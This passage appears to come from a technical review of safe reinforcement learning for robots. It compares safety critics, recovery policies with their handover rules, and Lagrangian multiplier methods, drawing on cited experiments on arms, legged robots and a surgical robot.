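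| Critic | Unsafe attempts caught, familiar setup | Unsafe attempts caught, changed setup | False alarms, changed setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQRL-style | 58% | 51% | 35% |
| Ensemble of five critics | 82% | 43% | 15% |
| SEVI | 82% | 57% | 9% |

SEVI missed 43% of the unsafe attempts in the changed setup, which should have been easy to recognize as unfamiliar because the critic's internal features were about seven times as far from the training data as usual. An uncertainty threshold therefore reduces the danger of unfamiliar scenes but does not remove it. The ensemble takes 8.2 milliseconds per check, which is slower than SEVI but hardly matters on an arm that acts every 100 milliseconds.

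### Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

Discounting gives a distant failure a low value even if it is certain. A receding-horizon critic avoids this by predicting whether the robot will get through the next $H$ steps without a failure. Each recorded step is labeled 1 if no failure follows within $H$ steps and 0 otherwise, and the critic learns to predict this label without Bellman updates. A certain failure has the same target at any distance within the horizon, but training gives less weight to more distant failures because their link to the current state is less reliable.

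*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* compared prediction horizons for a safety critic on a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. The critic was trained on flat ground, then tested with pushes and uneven terrain. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and blocked too many actions, which reduced the reward and sometimes the success rate. A longer horizon can give earlier warning, but it is useful only if the critic can still predict that far ahead.

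The walking robot's method trains several critics and relies mainly on the more pessimistic ones. But when the critics disagree, its filter changes the action less, whereas SEVI intervenes more. This difference makes some sense because the walking robot's filter uses the critics to choose the direction of its correction, so a poor estimate could make things worse. SEVI can instead switch to a recovery policy learned from human demonstrations.

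Li and colleagues' method also looks only a few steps ahead, using a learned model to predict upcoming states and failures. When they replaced this model in simulation with a critic of the *Recovery RL* type, failed episodes rose by 92% in the soccer task and by 14–32% in the other three. The swap changed both the horizon and the type of network, so it does not show which change mattered. During 50 training episodes per task on the real arm, the complete method had 73% fewer failures than the same learner without a critic or recovery policy.

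### Critics trained apart from the task policy

A critic can avoid depending on the task policy by estimating the risk of failure if the robot acts as safely as possible from the next step on. This risk reflects whether failure is still avoidable, which does not change as the task policy learns. For the slightly tilted plug, the estimated risk would be low whether the current policy tends to push or to back off.

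Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, trained such a critic alongside a task policy but with its own reward and memory. In a simulated driving task, they then used it to filter four policies it had not trained with, including one that acted at random. Three never left the safe region, and the fourth stayed safe in 98.8% of episodes. However, the filtered policy performed worse on the task, scoring 7 on average, compared with 46 for an unfiltered policy that was almost never safe. Sue and colleagues warn that a filter that ignores the task can also cause deadlocks, in which the policy keeps proposing an action and the filter keeps rejecting it. In a deployment test on a soft robotic limb, the filter kept the limb within its limits, but only with a very conservative threshold.

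*FAITH* replaces the probability of a violation with its severity. Designers supply a harm function $h$ that is positive during a violation and negative before it, for example based on the distance to a person. The critic learns the worst harm that will occur if the robot acts as well as it can:

$$Q(s,a)=\max\Big\{h(s),\ \min_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big\}.$$

This is the reachability equation from model-based filters with the sign reversed, except that the next state $s'$ comes from recorded experience instead of a model. Since $h$ also varies between safe states, the critic can learn from near misses and depends less on actual failures. However, designers need a measure of distance to danger, which is hard to define for failures such as a bent pin or a spilled drink.

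A second network, the backup actor, learns to find the safest next action. The critic's estimates assume that the robot takes these actions, so the backup actor occasionally takes control during training to include them in the critic's data. In simulation, a humanoid with 29 joints stayed clear of a protected region 99.95% of the time while walking and kept 97% of the reward it earned without the safety filter. The same policies later ran on a real Unitree G1, but only as a demonstration after training.

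A safety critic whose estimates are based on a perfect backup controller allows the task policy to continue up to the last point from which that controller could still avoid harm. If the real backup controller is slower or less precise, the robot is already too close to avoid harm when the filter intervenes.

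## Recovery policies and the handover of control

A safety critic can reject a dangerous action, but the robot still has to do something. A walking robot that stops mid-step may fall. Many methods therefore hand control to a recovery policy, and designers must decide when it takes over, what it does and when it hands control back. The rescue fails if the recovery policy takes over too late, but if it takes over too early or keeps control too long, the task policy gets little practice at the difficult part of the task.

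### How Recovery RL works

Recovery RL, by Thananjeyan and colleagues, uses a safety critic to decide when to take over. At each step:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The critic estimates the risk of executing it.
3. If the estimate is at or below a threshold $\varepsilon$, the robot executes the action. Otherwise it executes an action from the recovery policy.
4. The robot stores the result and updates the task policy, the recovery policy and the critic.

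The critic evaluates the proposed action as well as the state, so the recovery policy can take over before the robot reaches a dangerous state. The task policy regains control as soon as it proposes an action that passes the critic's check. The recovery policy ignores the task reward and learns to choose actions with the lowest estimated risk.

Before the task policy starts exploring, the critic and the recovery policy train on recorded violations. The recordings don't have to show the robot attempting the task. For most of their experiments, Thananjeyan and colleagues drove the robot towards the nearest obstacle from random starting points.

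In a simulated task where an arm has to lift one block without toppling its neighbours, the method did much worse without pretraining. Freezing the critic and the recovery policy after pretraining reduced performance much less, so most of the useful safety knowledge came from the recordings. The full set of recordings had 20,000 steps, of which 363 were violations, but 1,000 steps were enough for good performance. If the share of violations was the same, those 1,000 steps contained only about 18.

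### Which action gets the credit

When the recovery policy takes over, the robot executes a different action from the one the task policy proposed, which creates a problem for training the task policy. Suppose a USB plug touches the socket at an angle. The task policy's value estimates are 0.8 for pushing and 0.6 for straightening the plug, so it proposes a push. The critic rejects the push, and the recovery policy backs the arm away to a position with a value of 0.5.

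If the robot stores the action it executed, the task policy learns that backing away is worth about 0.5. Its estimate for pushing stays at 0.8 because the robot never pushed. The task policy therefore proposes the push again, and the arm can repeat the cycle indefinitely.

Recovery RL instead stores the outcome under the action that the task policy proposed, which is called relabelling. The estimate for pushing now falls towards 0.5, and the task policy eventually switches to straightening the plug. In effect, it learns in a modified environment where a dangerous proposal triggers a rescue:

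$$P'(s'\mid s,a)=\begin{cases}P(s'\mid s,a) & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)\le\varepsilon,\\ P(s'\mid s,a_{\text{rec}}) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The critic and the recovery policy still train on the executed action, since they need to learn its real consequences.

In the block-lifting simulation, the robot rarely completed the task without relabelling. That is strong evidence for relabelling on one task, but other methods work without it. Shithil and Liu store the executed actions, and their arm still learned the USB task. Its task policy trained on successful demonstrations throughout, which may have drawn it away from the actions the critic kept blocking.

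Relabelling also prevents the task policy from learning which actions are dangerous. In the stored data, pushing the tilted plug leads to a harmless retreat, so the policy learns that the push is unhelpful but not that it bends pins. If the recovery policy leaves the plug well aligned, the task policy may even learn to favour the push. As with a safety filter, a policy trained this way may be unsafe once the recovery policy is switched off.

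### A surgical robot that learns from images

Thananjeyan and colleagues also trained policies on hardware, using the da Vinci Research Kit, a cable-driven surgical robot with delicate and expensive arms. The robot had to move its instrument tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching red 3D-printed obstacles. The policy received only a small overhead camera image. The pretraining data consisted of 6,000 recorded steps, 649 of which violated the constraint.

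In the first experiment, Recovery RL achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the better of two alternatives, an unconstrained learner and one that adds an adjustable penalty for risk. It also beat both in a second experiment, where the robot had to avoid an invisible zone in the middle of the workspace. Both experiments trained the methods on the robot itself, but three runs per method is a small sample, and the paper tested the other safe learning methods only in simulation.

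To find out why violations still happened, Thananjeyan and colleagues checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when each one occurred. The ranges below cover two versions of the policy.

| Task | Violations with the recovery policy already in control |
|---|---|
| Simulated maze | 83–86% |
| Simulated maze, camera images | 58–72% |
| Simulated block lifting | 95–98% |
| Simulated block lifting, moving obstacle | 27–55% |
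| da Vinci robot | 0% |

In most of the simulated tasks, the critic flagged the danger but the rescue failed. These figures count a warning that came too late as a failed rescue, so the recovery policy did not necessarily choose bad actions. On the real robot, the critic never flagged the danger. With the discount of 0.55 and threshold of 0.05 used there, even a perfect critic would have warned of an inevitable collision only five steps ahead. A better recovery policy would not have prevented these violations, because control never passed to it.

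### Choosing the recovery behaviour

A recovery policy that learns only from the critic will reproduce the critic's errors. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore also tried a planner, which uses a learned model of the robot to find the sequence of actions with the lowest total risk over the next 5 to 15 steps. On the block-lifting tasks, the planner did much better than the learned policy. The researchers suspect that considering several steps together makes up for errors in the critic.

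Li and colleagues found the opposite with their method, FARL. When they replaced its recovery policy with a planner in simulation, failed episodes rose by 11–17% in three tasks and by 130% in the soccer task. But their recovery policy had learned from demonstrations of successful escapes, which contain information that a critic lacks. The two results are compatible if a recovery policy learned from demonstrations works better than a planner, and a planner works better than a policy learned from the critic alone, but nobody has compared all three on the same task.

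An existing cautious policy can also serve as the fallback, as in the method of Wendl and colleagues. For a walking robot, engineers can use a conventional balance controller.

For on-robot training, Li and colleagues recorded 40 to 80 trajectories each of successes, failures and recoveries, which took a person 30 to 60 minutes per task. FARL uses these recordings to train the task policy, the recovery policy and a model that predicts failures. Only the task policy keeps learning on the robot, because exploration yields too few failures to update the other two reliably. The Franka arm had to push an object around a wall, push an object past a decorative flower that a person kept moving, and kick a ball across uneven turf.

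The 73% reduction in failures during this training is a reduction in failing state-action pairs, so one long failure can count many times. The figure does not measure how much less often someone had to step in.

It is also unclear whether recovery improved learning. Averaged over the three tasks, the return rose by 11.3% during training with FARL and, by the same calculation, about 15% for the learner without recovery. FARL started with a higher return on every task and finished ahead on two. Li and colleagues prove that replacing risky actions can speed up learning, but the proof assumes that safe actions are also better for the task on average. That assumption can fail when the task requires risky contact, such as pushing a plug into a socket.

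### Handing control back

If a recovery policy takes over and returns control at the same threshold, control can switch rapidly between it and the task policy. For example, a recovery policy might take over when a walking robot tilts more than 15° and return control when the tilt falls below 15°. It brings the robot to 14.9°, but the robot tilts past 15° again under the task policy, and the recovery policy takes over a moment later. This rapid switching keeps the robot close to danger and interrupts the task policy before it can finish a movement. Shithil and Liu, whose method returns control once the proposed actions pass its risk and uncertainty thresholds, acknowledge that rapid switching can happen near failures early in training.

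One remedy is to make the condition for returning control stricter than the one for taking it, for example a tilt below 8°. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, instead predict what the task policy would do next. They define a trigger set of states that are close to a fall but from which the recovery policy should still be able to save the robot. For a 12.7 kg Unitree A1, it includes any state in which:

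- the body is lower than 20 cm or higher than 30 cm,
- it tilts by more than about 15° in any direction,
- it moves sideways at more than 0.5 m/s, or
- it rolls at more than 0.5 radians per second.

The recovery policy takes over when the robot enters the trigger set. Before control returns to the task policy, an approximate physics model predicts the next few steps under that policy. If any predicted state is in the trigger set, the recovery policy keeps control.

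Yang and colleagues varied the length of this look-ahead in simulation, on a "catwalk" task where a four-legged robot has to walk with its left and right feet close together. Each step of the look-ahead covers 0.016 seconds.

| Look-ahead | Falls | Uses of the recovery policy | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| 5 steps | 548 | 104,532 | 1,677 |
| 10 steps | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
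| 20 steps | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |

A look-ahead of 0.08 seconds made almost no difference, while one of 0.32 seconds cut falls by 63%. Enlarging the trigger set was a less efficient way to improve safety, since halving the permitted sideways speed and roll rate reduced falls from 335 to 275 but cut the reward by more than half.

The real A1 ran without the look-ahead because predicting so many steps took too much computing time. Instead, the recovery controller kept control for one second after each takeover. Like the look-ahead, a fixed period prevents rapid switching, but it can interrupt the task for longer than necessary. The hardware results therefore support the trigger set and the one-second rule, and the evidence for the look-ahead comes only from simulation.

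| Task on the real robot | Training time | Falls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking efficiently | 45 minutes | 0 | 34% less energy than the standard trot |
| Catwalk | 29 minutes | 0 | feet 41% closer together |
| Balancing on two legs | 28 minutes | fewer than 5 | up to four jumps in a row instead of two |

The abstract reports fewer than five falls in total over 115 minutes, but the times for the three tasks add up to 102 minutes. The difference may be due to automatic repositioning and battery changes, which the 45-minute figure excludes.

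All the falls happened in the balancing task, which was also the only one where the policy had trained in simulation beforehand. The recovery controller ran for 82.5% of the steps at the start of this task and 67.5% at the end. The task policy therefore controlled the robot for perhaps a quarter of the 28 minutes, so up to four falls is a worse record than it would be if the policy had been in control the whole time. In the efficient-walking task, use of the recovery controller dropped from 20% to nearly zero, which shows that the task policy had learned to stay out of the trigger set.

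Yang and colleagues relabel actions as Recovery RL does, but also subtract 1 from the reward at every step on which the recovery policy acts. This probably helped, because it penalizes dangerous proposals even when the recovery works perfectly.

Neither Recovery RL nor the trigger set method caused a fall during the first batch of training data on the real catwalk task, but Recovery RL's recovery policy acted on 75.6% of the steps, compared with 6.8% for the trigger set. Recovery RL's critic, trained in simulation on a policy that deliberately caused failures, greatly overestimated the danger on the real robot.

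### How takeovers bias policy gradients

Recovery RL's learner can reuse data from other policies, but policy-gradient methods such as the widely used proximal policy optimization (PPO) assume that the current policy chose the actions in the data. They make an action more likely if it led to a higher return than expected. Suppose the recovery policy backs the plug away from the socket and the return is then higher than expected. An ordinary update would make the task policy more likely to back away, even though the task policy did not choose that action.

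Importance sampling, a standard correction, weights each action by the ratio of its likelihood under the task policy to its likelihood under the policy that chose it. This does not work for a deterministic recovery policy, because the policy has no probability density over continuous actions and the ratio is therefore undefined.

SafeExplorer, by Daneshmand and colleagues, leaves the recovery steps out of the part of the gradient that adjusts action probabilities:

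$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{mix}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_t \mathbf 1[s_t\in\mathcal R]\ \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)\,r(\tau)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal R$ is the safe region where the task policy $\pi_\theta$ acts, $\theta$ are the policy's parameters, and $r(\tau)$ is the return of the whole episode, including the part under the recovery policy. The indicator $\mathbf 1[s_t\in\mathcal R]$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. The formula gives the exact gradient of $J_{\text{mix}}$, the expected return of the two policies together, because the recovery policy does not depend on $\theta$. The practical algorithm adds the usual approximations of PPO.

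Daneshmand and colleagues argue that relabelling also biases such an update. In their experiments, however, the state alone triggers a takeover, so the action the task policy would have proposed does not affect what follows. That action's contribution to the update should average to zero, which suggests that relabelling does harm there mainly by adding noise.

A task policy trained without the recovery steps learns nothing about how to act in danger. SafeExplorer therefore also trains it to imitate the recovery policy, but only on rescues that succeeded. Restricting imitation to successful rescues mattered most on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, where 8.7% of rescues ended in a fall. The method reached the target reward in all ten runs with this restriction, while no version without it did so in more than two.

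The experiments took place entirely in simulation, and the training runs would last between 44 and 111 hours on a real robot. Daneshmand and colleagues also counted the falls that occurred while the recovery policy itself was learning:

| Simulated robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Falls while training the recovery policy | Reduction without those falls | Reduction including them |
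|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 168 | 255-fold | 21-fold |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 17,723 | 43-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Unitree Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 5,469 | 21-fold | 2.8-fold |

The larger reductions apply if a recovery controller already exists or can learn in a simulator, where falls are harmless. If the controller has to learn on the same robot, most of the benefit on Ant and Go1 disappears, unless many later training runs reuse it.

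### When no rescue is possible

A recovery policy cannot help once the robot has passed the point of no return. For a walking robot, one way to judge this is the capture point, the spot where the robot would have to place its foot to come to rest. In a simple model with body height $z$, sideways speed $v$ and gravitational acceleration $g$, its distance from the body is

$$x=v\sqrt{z/g}.$$

At a height of 25 cm and a speed of 0.5 m/s, the A1 would need to step 8 cm to the side to stop in a single step. At 0.7 m/s it would need to step 11 cm, which is too far for a recovery policy limited to 10 cm. Yang and colleagues chose their initial trigger set so that this distance would not exceed 10 cm, then adjusted the set on the real robot while a random policy controlled it. The recovery controller still occasionally failed to prevent a fall.

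The recovery policy's ability also affects how late it can take over and still prevent a failure, so the takeover rule has to match that policy.

A bad enough recovery policy is worse than none. On a simulated two-legged walker, Daneshmand and colleagues found that weak recovery controllers led to about three times as many falls as PPO alone and prevented the robot from learning the task. They recommend testing a recovery controller before training by starting it in states from which the robot would otherwise fall and measuring how often it succeeds.

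In FARL's soccer task, the last chance to keep the ball within the boundary comes before the kick, when the robot's own position and speed may look normal.

### A person as the recovery policy

In the human-in-the-loop system of Luo, Xu and colleagues, the operator makes all the handover decisions. A person can also fix a problem rather than only retreat from it, for instance by straightening a tilted plug so that the task can continue.

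However, people react slowly. If an operator takes half a second to respond, an arm pressing a plug forward at 10 mm/s against a stiffness of 20 N/mm would add 100 newtons of force in that time. The arm therefore still needs a limit on its contact force.

Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest having a critic detect danger and call a human supervisor, who carries out the rescue. This could suit tasks where danger is easier to recognize than to escape, as in their simulated block lifting. The supervisor would no longer have to watch constantly, but the robot would have to wait safely for help, which is often possible for an arm but not for a robot that is falling.

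Human corrections raise the same question of credit as automatic ones. A robot that copied every correction would also learn the operator's mistakes. Daneshmand and colleagues expect their rule of imitating only successful rescues to work for human takeovers too, but they have not tested this.

Newer systems reduce the need for live intervention. Shithil and Liu, and Li and colleagues, record a person rescuing the robot before training and turn the recordings into a recovery policy.

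An operator's workload would depend on how often the robot needs rescuing. In one of SafeExplorer's simulated Ant runs, the recovery policy took control 16,366 times, or about once every 24 seconds of robot time. At that rate, an operator would have to step in about 50 times in a 20-minute session.

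## Lagrangian methods and violations during training

Lagrangian methods change the objective that training maximizes, rather than taking over the robot's actions as a recovery policy does. They became a standard baseline partly because they need no model or backup controller and only small changes to an existing learning algorithm. However, they correct a policy only after it has exceeded its safety budget.

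### A price on cost

A Lagrangian method turns the constrained problem into a single score. Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a policy, $J_c(\pi)$ its expected total cost and $d$ the budget. The score is

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge0 .$$

The number $\lambda$ is called the Lagrange multiplier, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a learned price of violating the constraint. If success earns a reward of 1 and each step above a force limit counts as one violation, a multiplier of 0.1 means ten such steps cancel out one success.

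Training alternates between two updates:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta\big[J_r(\pi_\theta)-\lambda J_c(\pi_\theta)\big],\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha\,(\hat J_c-d)\big).$$

The policy update changes the parameters $\theta$ to increase reward and reduce cost, with cost weighted by the current Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier update raises this weight when the measured cost $\hat J_c$ is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below the limit. The constants $\eta$ and $\alpha$ set the step sizes.

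With a fixed penalty, the designers have to guess how much weight to give the cost. A Lagrangian method adjusts that weight during training, and the weight should settle at the value where the policy just meets the cost limit.

### Why the price rises too late

Lagrangian methods measure the constraint cost by running the policy. If the Lagrange multiplier starts at zero, it can therefore rise only after the robot has exceeded the cost limit.

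In the following example, a policy trained at a constant price $\lambda$ would eventually have a cost of $\max(0,\,5-4\lambda)$. The budget is 1, so the right price is also 1. In each round, training moves the policy halfway to its eventual cost, and the price changes by 0.2 times the excess:

$$J\leftarrow J+0.5\,\big(\max(0,\,5-4\lambda)-J\big),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+0.2\,(J-1)\big).$$

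Both updates use the values from the previous round.

| Round | Cost $J$ | Price $\lambda$ | Over budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0.00 | yes |
| 1 | 5.00 | 0.80 | yes |
| 2 | 3.40 | 1.60 | yes |
| 3 | 1.70 | 2.08 | yes |
| 4 | 0.85 | 2.22 | no |
| 8 | 0.05 | 1.74 | no |
| 11 | 0.01 | 1.16 | no |
| 13 | 0.68 | 0.80 | no |
| 14 | 1.25 | 0.73 | yes |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.91 | yes |

The Lagrange multiplier keeps rising as long as the safety cost is over budget, so by round 4 it is more than twice what it should be. The cost then falls almost to zero, which might mean that a robot barely moves. Meanwhile, the multiplier drops too far, and the cost is over budget again from round 14 to round 18. Later swings get smaller.

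Starting with the correct multiplier, $\lambda=1$, does not prevent this. The policy needs time to change, so the cost is still over budget in rounds 0 to 2 while $\lambda$ climbs to 2.3.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains the swings with control theory. The Lagrange multiplier is a running sum of past constraint violations, which makes it an integral controller, and such controllers tend to overshoot. In simulation, larger multiplier updates made the swings smaller and faster until they disappeared, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the policy earned less reward. Convergence proofs, however, usually require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so many policies may violate the constraint before the multiplier takes full effect.

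### Proportional and derivative terms

Stooke and colleagues replaced the running sum with a PID controller, a common tool for keeping a measured quantity at a set value. After each round, it calculates the excess $\Delta=\hat J_c-d$, updates the sum $I\leftarrow\max(0,\,I+\Delta)$ and sets

$$\lambda=\max\Big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\max\big(0,\ \hat J_c-\hat J_{c,\text{prev}}\big)\Big).$$

The integral term, $K_I I$, is essentially the original rule. It is still needed because it keeps raising the multiplier until no steady constraint violation remains.

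The proportional term, $K_P\Delta$, depends only on the latest excess. It raises the multiplier quickly after a violation and lowers it as soon as the cost is under budget. Adding it to the example with $K_P=0.2$ reduces the second peak in cost from 1.77 to 1.37. The cost is still over budget in rounds 0 to 3 because this term, too, raises the multiplier only after a violation has been measured.

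The derivative term adds to the multiplier when the cost is rising, even if the cost is still below the budget. Between rounds 12 and 13 of the example, the cost rises from 0.19 to 0.68 while the original rule is still lowering the multiplier. With $K_D=0.5$, the derivative term would add about 0.24. The term is zero when the cost falls, so it doesn't hold back an improvement.

Stooke and colleagues make two further changes that keep learning stable when the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ changes quickly. They train separate critics for reward and cost, so that a new $\lambda$ does not make old value estimates wrong. They also divide the policy's gradient by $1+\lambda$, since a large $\lambda$ would otherwise change the policy too much in one update.

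They tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals or press buttons among hazards. The original rule overshot or oscillated in most environments. Adding the proportional term reduced the total excess cost during training over a wide range of settings in all four environments in the main comparison. In a button-pressing task with a walking robot with 12 joints, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot. Some of these runs lasted 40 million steps, which would take more than nine days on a robot acting 50 times a second.

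Later comparisons are less favourable. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and the original rule, even after considerable tuning.

### Newer multiplier rules

PID has three gains to tune, and settings that work on one task often fail on another. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which adds two things to the rule that updates the Lagrange multiplier.

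One is a temporary budget that starts at the current cost and tightens gradually towards $d$. If the cost starts at a steady 5 and the final budget is 1, the temporary budget after $t$ rounds is

$$r(t)=1+4\,(1+ct)\,e^{-ct}.$$

With $c=0.5$, it is 3.9 after two rounds, 2.6 after four and 1.2 after ten. This prevents the Lagrange multiplier from rising abruptly at the start. The other addition is an observer that estimates the effect of noise and policy changes on the cost. The multiplier's update rule then compensates for that effect.

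In simulation, ADRC reduced the share of training spent in violation by up to 74%, the size of violations by up to 89% and the average cost by up to 67%. The gains varied widely between tasks and learning algorithms. The table shows the share of training in violation for three common algorithms:

| Algorithm and task | Original rule | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, racing car | 81% | 72% | 47% |
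| TRPO, racing car | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| TD3, racing car | 75% | 73% | 71% |
| TRPO, pushing a box | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| TD3, pushing a box | 81% | 70% | 41% |

Even in the best result in the table, the policy is over budget for 29% of training. The temporary budget also permits early violations, which are harmless in a simulator but could damage a real robot. The ADRC paper leaves robots to future work.

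Augmented Lagrangian methods make the penalty itself react to the size of the excess. For a cost estimate $Q_c$, the penalty is

$$\frac{\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\rho\,(Q_c-d)\big)^2-\lambda^2}{2\rho},$$

where $\rho$ sets the strength of the reaction. The effective price is the slope of this penalty, $\max(0,\,\lambda+\rho(Q_c-d))$. In round 1 of the example, with $\rho=0.2$, it would be 1.6 instead of 0.8. The extra 0.8 works much like PID's proportional term, but applies within the policy update, before $\lambda$ itself has changed.

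*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan et al., 2026) combines this penalty with a diffusion policy, which produces an action by removing noise from a random one in several steps. The method met the budget on every simulated task tested. Adding the same penalty to SAC brought no consistent improvement, so the penalty alone does not explain the result. The method also averages several cost critics, and the penalty's instant reaction helps only if their cost estimate is right.

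A single Lagrange multiplier also applies the same penalty weight everywhere, so the policy can end up too cautious in open space and too risky near obstacles. A multiplier network gives each state its own multiplier, but it can spread excessively large values from dangerous states to nearby safe ones, which makes the swings worse.

ALaM, a method from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, combines such a network with the augmented penalty. At each update, it computes a target price for every sampled state,

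$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s)=\max\big(0,\ \lambda(s)+\rho F(s)\big),$$

where $F(s)$ is the expected discounted cost from that state, and trains the network to match it. If violations stay too large, $\rho$ grows by 1% at a time up to a maximum.

On eight simulated tasks with five runs each, ALaM had the best overall balance of reward and cost. The Lagrange multipliers it learned made physical sense, rising around obstacles at higher speeds, where the robot would need more room to brake. The convergence proof relies on strong assumptions, including that cost is a convex function of the policy. The experiments relaxed the limit on $F$ from zero to 0.1 to avoid excessive caution, so a 10% chance of an immediate one-step violation would be acceptable.

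Another approach is to stop the pressure towards safety from fading once the policy is within budget. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) searches near each action the policy proposes for one with a lower predicted cost, and trains the policy towards it. This guidance has its own multiplier, which grows while the search finds safer actions and does not shrink afterwards, so the guidance returns at full strength as soon as the policy drifts back over the boundary. In simulation, this reduced both the average cost and its variation on most tasks.

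If the multiplier $\lambda$ is chosen outright instead of adjusted in steps, the exact solution is its maximum value when the policy is over budget and zero when it is under, because the score is linear in $\lambda$. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make this response gradual with the latest of these rules. They report that the method met its average-cost budget in all six settings.

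### Training Minitaur with a multiplier

Ha and colleagues' experiment on the four-legged Minitaur is still the most informative one for on-robot training. The policy maximizes reward plus $\lambda f$, where $f$ is a tilt signal that is positive within the limits on pitch and roll. $\lambda$ increases when the average of $f$ is negative. This average includes stored data from earlier policies as well as recent data, which probably delays changes in $\lambda$ further.

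On flat ground, the robot learned to walk forwards and backwards in about 1.5 hours, with roughly 60,000 steps per gait. Two of the three runs needed no manual resets. In the third, someone had to free the robot twice from a corner of the training area. An earlier system took two hours to learn a single gait and needed hundreds of interventions.

The robot needed no manual resets because a hand-designed controller stood it up whenever it fell. The paper gives no fall count for the hardware. At 50 steps a second, 120,000 steps take only 40 minutes, so the robot was not practising for much of the 1.5 hours. Getting up may account for part of this time, since each reset took more than 12 seconds.

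The multiplier only partly explains the lack of interventions. A scheduler also chose which gait to practise so that the robot always tried to walk towards the centre of the 5 m by 2 m area. In simulation, this cut the number of times the robot left the area to 5–10% of the usual figure. Training took longer on more difficult surfaces, at 5.5 hours on a soft mattress and 4.5 hours on doormats, and required 20 to 30 manual resets. Ha and colleagues attribute the increase largely to the smaller training areas.

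They compared falls with and without the constraint only in simulation, with five runs per method. The robot fell about 40 times with the learned multiplier and over 100 times with no safety term. A fixed penalty with a weight of 1 led to fewer falls than the multiplier, but a weight of 100 interfered with learning to walk. The multiplier therefore avoids the need to find the right weight by trial and error on the robot, where bad guesses mean more falls. A simple penalty can still help on a real robot, as it did in Shithil and Liu's USB sessions.

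*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) adapts the penalty weights during training, including on a real four-legged robot. As the robot approaches an unsafe state, the penalties grow and the weight on the main reward shrinks. According to the paper, no method yet guarantees near-zero violations during learning.

*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) used a state-dependent multiplier for a different purpose while training physical robots on eight manipulation tasks. The constraint limits how far the policy may depart from a human operator's corrections, and the limit varies with how reliable the operator is in each state. The high final success rates show that such multipliers can work on real robots, but not that they prevent collisions or excessive force.

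### Averages that hide bad episodes

A Lagrangian method can meet its budget on average even when many episodes far exceed it. One reason is that training rounds under budget can offset rounds over budget. In the worked example, the over-budget rounds up to round 18 exceed the budget by a total of 13.5, but subtracting the unused budget from the other rounds reduces that total to 6.0. This offsetting does not undo physical damage, so a socket that cracks in round 1 is still cracked in round 8, even if the robot handles it gently then.

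Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that many theoretical guarantees allow this kind of offsetting. Their algorithm has a bound on the total excess that doesn't allow offsetting and grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so it is about ten times as large after 10,000 episodes as after 100. The result applies only to problems with a small, finite set of states and actions.

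*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) tested whether under-budget episodes offset over-budget ones in practice. With the ordinary Lagrangian method, the total excess from over-budget episodes could grow in proportion to the number of episodes. A regularized version, which damps the updates, avoided this.

Averaging also hides differences between episodes of the same policy. As with Minitaur's limit on average tilt, a policy can stay within the budget despite an occasional very bad episode. *Saute RL* measured this spread during training on a simulated car that drives to goals among hazards:

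| Method | Mean cost | Exceeded in 10% of episodes | Exceeded in 1% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| Original multiplier rule | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Constraint on the worst episodes | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

PID reduced the mean cost, but its worst 1% of episodes were worse than with no constraint. Constraining the average cost of the worst episodes lowered costs much more, though one episode in a hundred still had a cost of at least 39. Sauté includes the remaining safety budget in the state the policy sees. It did best because the policy can change its behaviour as the budget runs out within an episode.

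A mean within the budget can also hide a complete failure in one training run. Liu and colleagues tested a Lagrangian version of SAC on a simulated hopping robot with a cost budget of 25. Over 100 episodes from each of five trained policies, the mean cost was 17.1, but the standard deviation was 34.1. These figures would result if four policies had no cost and the fifth had a cost of about 85 in every episode, more than three times the budget.

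Counting safe episodes makes such problems easier to see. *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports that PPO with a multiplier had a safe-episode probability of 47% on a simulated task in which a simple robot drives to a goal. TRPO with a multiplier reached 79%, but largely because it did little of the task. Its reward from safe episodes was 0.09, compared with 1.3 for PPO.

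## Trust-region methods and bounded policy updates

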